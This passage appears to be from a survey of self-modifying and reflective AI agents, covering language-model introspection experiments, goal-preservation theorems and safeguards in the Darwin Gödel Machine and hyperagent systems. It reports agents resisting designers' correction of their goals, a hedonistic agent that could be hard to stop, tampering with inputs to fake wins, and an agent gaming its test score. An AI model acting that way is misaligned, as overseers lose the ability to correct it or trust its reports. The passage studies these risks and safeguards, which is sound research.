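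This difference affects how each system recovers from a faulty change. A programmer using Black who installs a faulty `eval-var` at level 1 can repair it from level 2, where the standard procedures still work. If a hyperagent's improver deletes its own ability to edit files, there is no higher level from which it can restore that ability. The system recovers because a fixed outer loop, which chooses parents and runs tests, can return to an earlier agent in the archive. The loop serves as the next level up, but the agent can't add its own code there. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a fully self-referential system could also modify how it selects and evaluates agents. They kept the selection rule fixed in their main experiments to isolate the effect of the agents' own edits.

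3-Lisp gives a program more levels to work on than a hyperagent has, but less freedom at each. A 3-Lisp program can run its own code at any level, but the standard interpreter's text stays the same at all of them. A hyperagent has only one level, where it can rewrite all the code of its improver.

### Can a language model describe its own state?

All these agents lack a description of what happens inside the model. The model might supply one if it could report on its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. Asking the model is not enough, because models learn from a great deal of writing in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description unrelated to its activations.

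In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gets around this problem by changing the model's activations, in experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. To find how a Claude model represents dust, for example, he recorded its activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he added the "dust" difference to its activations.

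A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. The order matters because a model that had already written "dust" unprompted could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. Making the same injections before unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more "yes" answers, so they weren't just making the model agreeable. But when Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 trials suggested any introspection.

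In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it, without mentioning injected thoughts. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also added the numbers representing "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the earlier activations. This meets one of Lindsey's conditions for introspection, that a report must change if the state it describes changes. It is also one direction of Smith's causal connection.

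*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) looked for the mechanism in models whose weights are public. Before its later training, Gemma 3 27B could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared only at the stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

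Training may also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Detection works roughly by overriding a default answer of "no". Some features in the layers after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce that answer. Naming the concept depends mostly on different, later layers.

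This separation fits an independent result in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which repeated the test on large open models. The models could detect an injection but not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect concepts injected into it. The model normally denied any injection, although its middle layers carried clear signs of one. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its guesses among nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about the right answer, up from 0.61. This is still well below the roughly 3.17 bits that perfect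 guessing would give if the nine were equally likely.

### An alarm or a self-description?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these results show introspection. In Lindsey's test, every trial with an injection is also an unusual trial, so a model could pass by claiming an injection whenever anything is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in none of the ordinary trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of the trials where only the prompt was odd.

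They then had the models classify each case as an injection, a manipulated prompt or neither. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 40.2% of real injections correctly and mislabelled another 37.6% as manipulated prompts. None of the models reliably distinguished the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test is no evidence of introspection, but they don't conclude that the models lack it. They couldn't test the Claude models, which Anthropic doesn't make available for this kind of experiment.

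The comparison with reflective languages is also theirs. A reflective program has descriptions of its own state that it can act on. A language model always uses its activations, but it may not have descriptions of them that it can act on. Accurate reports can't settle whether it does, because a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers got too large, and it would often be right. Such a rule would have a causal link to the model's state, but it wouldn't be a theory of the model.

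Other kinds of test have given equally uneven results, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence "mixed". Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The first model might have worked out what it would do and based its answer on that, which requires no description of its own workings. Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

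Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled success. Plunkett's team trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to five features of an item such as a refrigerator. The training examples never stated the weights. When asked for them, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For models without the training, the correlation was close to zero. But training may have stored facts about these preferences in the models, so they could have answered accurately without observing a choice as it happened.

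### A small reportable part

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic took a different approach. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activations that it is in a position to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

```
lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))
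```

Here h is the list of activations at some layer. J is the effect of a small change in h on the final layer's activations, at this point in the text or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. W turns final-layer activations into a score for each word, and the other two operations rescale the numbers. A word scores highly if h tends to make the model say it, now or later in the text, whatever the context.

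When a prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the model just counted. The lens showed words in the model's middle layers that the model did not write, including "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". With this part of its activations suppressed, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model can report on a small set of representations but not on the much larger volume of processing around them. They note that the lens in its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and that its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

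They compare this set to the "global workspace" that one theory of the brain associates with conscious access, but take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss that comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Smith's requirements don't depend on the answer, since they concern what a system can do with an account of itself.

If the conclusion is right, a model's account of its own workings would be partial even if it were always honest and accurate. An agent could get a fuller account by running the lens on itself. If the model's weights are public, a harness could put the lens's output in the next prompt and add chosen numbers to the activations. These steps would resemble reifying and reinstalling. None of the agents compared here does this, and those built on closed models cannot.

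### Five systems compared

The entries for 3-Lisp follow Smith's own account. The rest apply his requirements to the published designs and are open to dispute.

| System | Embedded theory | Does the description follow the system? | Does the system follow the description? | Vantage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Lisp | the interpreter's code, with environments and continuations | yes, at each reflective call | yes, as soon as the program resumes | the level above, as often as needed |
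| Gödel machine | axioms about its hardware, software and goal | yes, through theorems about its current state | yes, once it has proved that a change is worthwhile | a proof searcher that it can rewrite |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the harness's code, but nothing about the weights | yes, through files and records of finished runs | yes, in the next agent | a fixed step that proposes changes, and fixed tests |
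| Gödel Agent | the harness's code, but nothing about the weights | mostly, though patches can leave source files out of date | yes, from the next call | inside the running agent |
| Hyperagents | the code of both parts, but nothing about the weights | yes, through files and earlier results | yes, in the next agent, including its improver | an editable improver inside a fixed loop |

The Gödel machine has the most complete theory of itself, but nobody has built one. The three agents that people have built meet the requirements reasonably well when reasoning about their harnesses, but hardly at all when reasoning about their models.

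### Do the requirements suit neural networks?

One might object that this verdict holds neural networks to a standard meant for symbolic programs, such as those written in Lisp. Smith treated computation as the manipulation of formal symbols, and he claimed that his architecture was general only for languages that run on a single processor. A neural network spreads what it has learned over billions of numbers, none of which can be read as a statement about the network. It may therefore be unfair to fault the network for lacking an explicit theory of itself.

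The best reply is that the requirements specify what an account of oneself has to do, but not what it has to be made of. Smith says most of his intuitions about reflection came from human reasoning and language. His canoeist works out her mistake with a brain, which is also a network, and nobody expects a written theory of canoeing inside it. What matters is that she can represent what she was doing and use that to change what she does next.

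Singh and colleagues suggest evidence of this kind that researchers could look for in a language model, none of which requires symbols. A representation that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it, for example to make an answer more cautious. Researchers should also be able to separate the representation from its usual trigger by creating large activations without an injection and injections without large activations.

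The objection still partly applies to the first requirement. Researchers can test whether a network's state affects its reports without deciding what counts as a theory, but to say that the network has an embedded theory, they must decide when one state is about another. Singh and colleagues offer no direct test for this, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes something a representation. Singh and colleagues also point out that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour, so a strict enough standard might exclude the canoeist too.

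## Would a self-modifying agent keep its goals and its tests?

An agent that can rewrite how it works may also be able to change its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would want to keep its goals unchanged. For example, an agent that wants to win at chess would decide against changing its goal to collecting stamps. It would win fewer games after the change, and it makes the decision while it still wants to win them.

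This argument assumes that the agent has a definite goal, can foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour, and judges that behaviour by its current goal. It also assumes that the agent chooses well and that nothing in its surroundings rewards it for having a different goal.

### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, with a choice of the policy (the rule for picking actions) or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. The utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but a guarantee for this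 agent therefore also covers less capable ones.

The three kinds of agent differ in how they value an action `a`:

```
hedonistic:  Q(a) = E[ u_new(h) + γ × V(h, present policy) ]
ignorant:    Q(a) = E[ u_now(h) + γ × V(h, present policy) ]
realistic:   Q(a) = E[ u_now(h) + γ × V(h, new policy) ]
```

Here h is the history after the action, E is the average over what might happen, and V is the value of everything that follows, calculated by the same rule. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. A hedonistic agent values each future step by the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future as if modifying itself would not change its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its modified self would do.

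Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that discovers it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is one game, a win is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0, and the program wins 60% of its games. If γ is 0.9, a value of 1 in every game from now on adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. After the rewrite, the program would rate every move equally and win only 5% of its games.

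| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.05 | keeps |

The realistic agent still counts 0.6 for the current game, because the new utility function only takes effect in the next one.

The hedonistic agent may be the most dangerous of the three. Once it regards every future as perfect, it might care only about surviving to enjoy it, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent might cause damage by accident. For instance, it might drive into a rock and wreck its computer because it assumes its later decisions will be as good as ever. Agents are typically ignorant in this sense if their designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world.

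### What the theorem requires

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value by the agent's own utility function and beliefs. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so a new policy that would act worse after any of them would have a lower expected value than the old one, and an optimal agent wouldn't choose it.

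The agent can still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with faster code that behaves the same way. Its designers therefore don't have to write a utility function that punishes self-modification. Such a function might also rule out useful changes. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a new policy may contain terrible instructions for a situation that never comes up.

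The theorem also requires that neither the utility function nor the environment responds to the modifications. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had studied a case without this condition in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), where the environment can read the agent's program but not alter it. In their "Simpleton Gambit", an agent receives the highest possible reward forever if it turns itself into a program that always takes the same action. An agent that maximises reward accepts, giving up its intelligence even though it has foreseen the consequences and judged them by its present goal, as Omohundro's argument requires. So even when the argument works, it shows only that the agent will keep its goal, and the agent may sacrifice anything else about itself that the goal doesn't need.

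A realistic agent can also keep its utility function but tamper with the inputs. The chess program would not replace its goal, but the theorem does not rule out the program altering the chessboard software to report wins that never happened. Ring and Orseau modelled this in a second 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, and concluded that a reward-maximising agent able to alter its own inputs would do so.

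Goal preservation is not always desirable. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it wouldn't change the function on its own. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent has a reason to stop learning.

### Agents that are nearly rational

No real agent chooses perfectly, and one might hope that an almost perfect agent would almost keep its goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this depends on the kind of imperfection. If an agent's choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε, then after t steps of possible self-modification it may have lost as much as:

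```
min( ε / γ^(t−1),  1 / (1 − γ) )
```

The second term is the most that any agent could obtain, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.03 after 10 steps, 1.7 after 50, and the full 10 by step 67.

The loss grows because of discounting. A loss of 1.7 that begins at step 50 counts as only 0.01 to the agent at step 1, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a modification that causes this loss. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster.

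Imperfect knowledge does less harm. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always choose the action they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent loses no more than it would if it couldn't modify itself. With an error of ε in its utility function, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) however long it runs, which is 0.2 in the example. The error doesn't build up because the agent never makes a change that is bad by its own nearly correct standards.

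These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. Still, given their result, Everitt's theorem offers little reassurance to someone building a real system, since any real system will make some poor choices.

### When tests take the place of goals

Agents built on language models fit this theory loosely. No such agent that edits its own harness calculates the expected utility of a rewrite over its whole future. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates each new agent by its test scores and never compares the new agent's goals with its parent's. The tests take the place of the theory's utility function, so the question becomes whether they keep measuring what people wanted.

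In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw a variant raise its score without doing the task as intended. Selection favours any change that raises the score, so the variant needn't have had a goal of its own. Ranking agents by score alone can't distinguish a better agent from one that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that gaming was more frequent when they left the code visible. Hiding a test therefore helps, but it isn't enough. A measure is out of an agent's reach only if everything it depends on is too, and this is hard to arrange because a test has to examine something the agent has produced. The chess program that reports false wins exploits the same weakness. In both cases, the evidence for meeting the standard becomes unreliable even though the standard itself hasn't changed.

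Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify whatever the benchmark fails to penalise. They found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they produced, and most of the changes the agents made improved their coding.

A test can also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. Hyperagents learned to predict whether reviewers had accepted research papers, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that a system trained this way will reproduce the reviewers' biases and may make them worse.

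### Safeguards and what they cost

The most important safeguard in both systems is that the agents can't edit the program that scores them and decides which ones to build on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that this makes their experiments safer and more stable, but prevents the system from being fully self-modifying. Another advantage, which they don't mention, is that people can replace these tests at any time without the agents' cooperation, whereas a realistic agent would resist a change to its utility function.

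The drawback of fixed tests is that they don't get better as the agents do. In the hyperagent experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the fixed tasks and scoring may be partly responsible.

They also kept a separate set of tasks that the agents never saw and used it only for the final evaluation. This stops an agent from learning the answers and can expose one that did well on the visible tasks for the wrong reasons. But it doesn't prevent gaming during the run, when the visible scores decide which agents have descendants. Withholding tests also deprives the agents of useful feedback. The Darwin machine showed hidden tests to the model that proposed improvements, which presumably made the proposals better and the tests less independent.

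Both teams ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with limits on time and computing resources. The hyperagents worked in a restricted set of files with no general access to the internet. The Darwin machine's agents had limited network access and couldn't modify the computer that hosted them, and the researchers didn't use the finished agents for real software development. Isolation limits the damage from a bad change, whatever caused it, but it also means the results are limited evidence of how an agent would behave with real users and live systems. A strict time limit also rules out changes that are slow but useful.

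Finally, both teams recorded every agent's ancestry and code changes so that people could trace a fault to the edit that introduced it and restore an earlier version. Keeping these records has little downside apart from the storage they use, but they help only after a faulty edit has been made, and only if someone reads them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that repeated edits could make an agent's code too complicated to understand. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that self-improving systems might eventually change faster than people can audit them.

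### The case for making more editable

Each fixed part reflects its designers' ideas about how improvement should work, and those ideas may be poor. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* argues that an agent that can't rewrite its own improvement machinery can explore fewer possibilities. EURISKO relied on its user to judge its results, and Ren and colleagues conclude from this that a system can't keep improving by itself without its own reliable way to evaluate results.

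Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the Darwin machine's search procedure fixed mainly to save money on computing. The procedure is ordinary code, so a coding agent could in principle improve it, but they thought reaching the same results that way might take exponentially more computing.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues later tried a small version of the idea by letting hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. In every run, the agents soon invented some form of a well-known method called upper confidence bounds, which adds a bonus to each agent's score:

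```
bonus = w × √( log(all children + 1) / (own children + 1) )
```

The weight w sets how much the bonus matters. If w is 0.1 and the archive's agents have 50 children in total, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 0.20 and one with nine gets 0.06, so the system doesn't neglect agents it has hardly tried.

| Rule for choosing parents | Median test score, five runs |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
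| Random at first, then rewritten by the agents | 0.491 |
| Written by the researchers | 0.532 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the agents' rules beat random choice, let alone the researchers' rule. It does show that a system can run with this part open to editing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues would also like to let hyperagents adapt their own evaluation.

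Letting an agent rewrite its own tests would be much riskier than letting it rewrite its rule for choosing parents. A bad rule lowers later agents' scores, so people can see that something is wrong, but a bad test may raise the scores and hide the problem. An agent could still propose new tasks to replace ones that had become too easy, provided that something it can't edit decides whether to adopt them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it.
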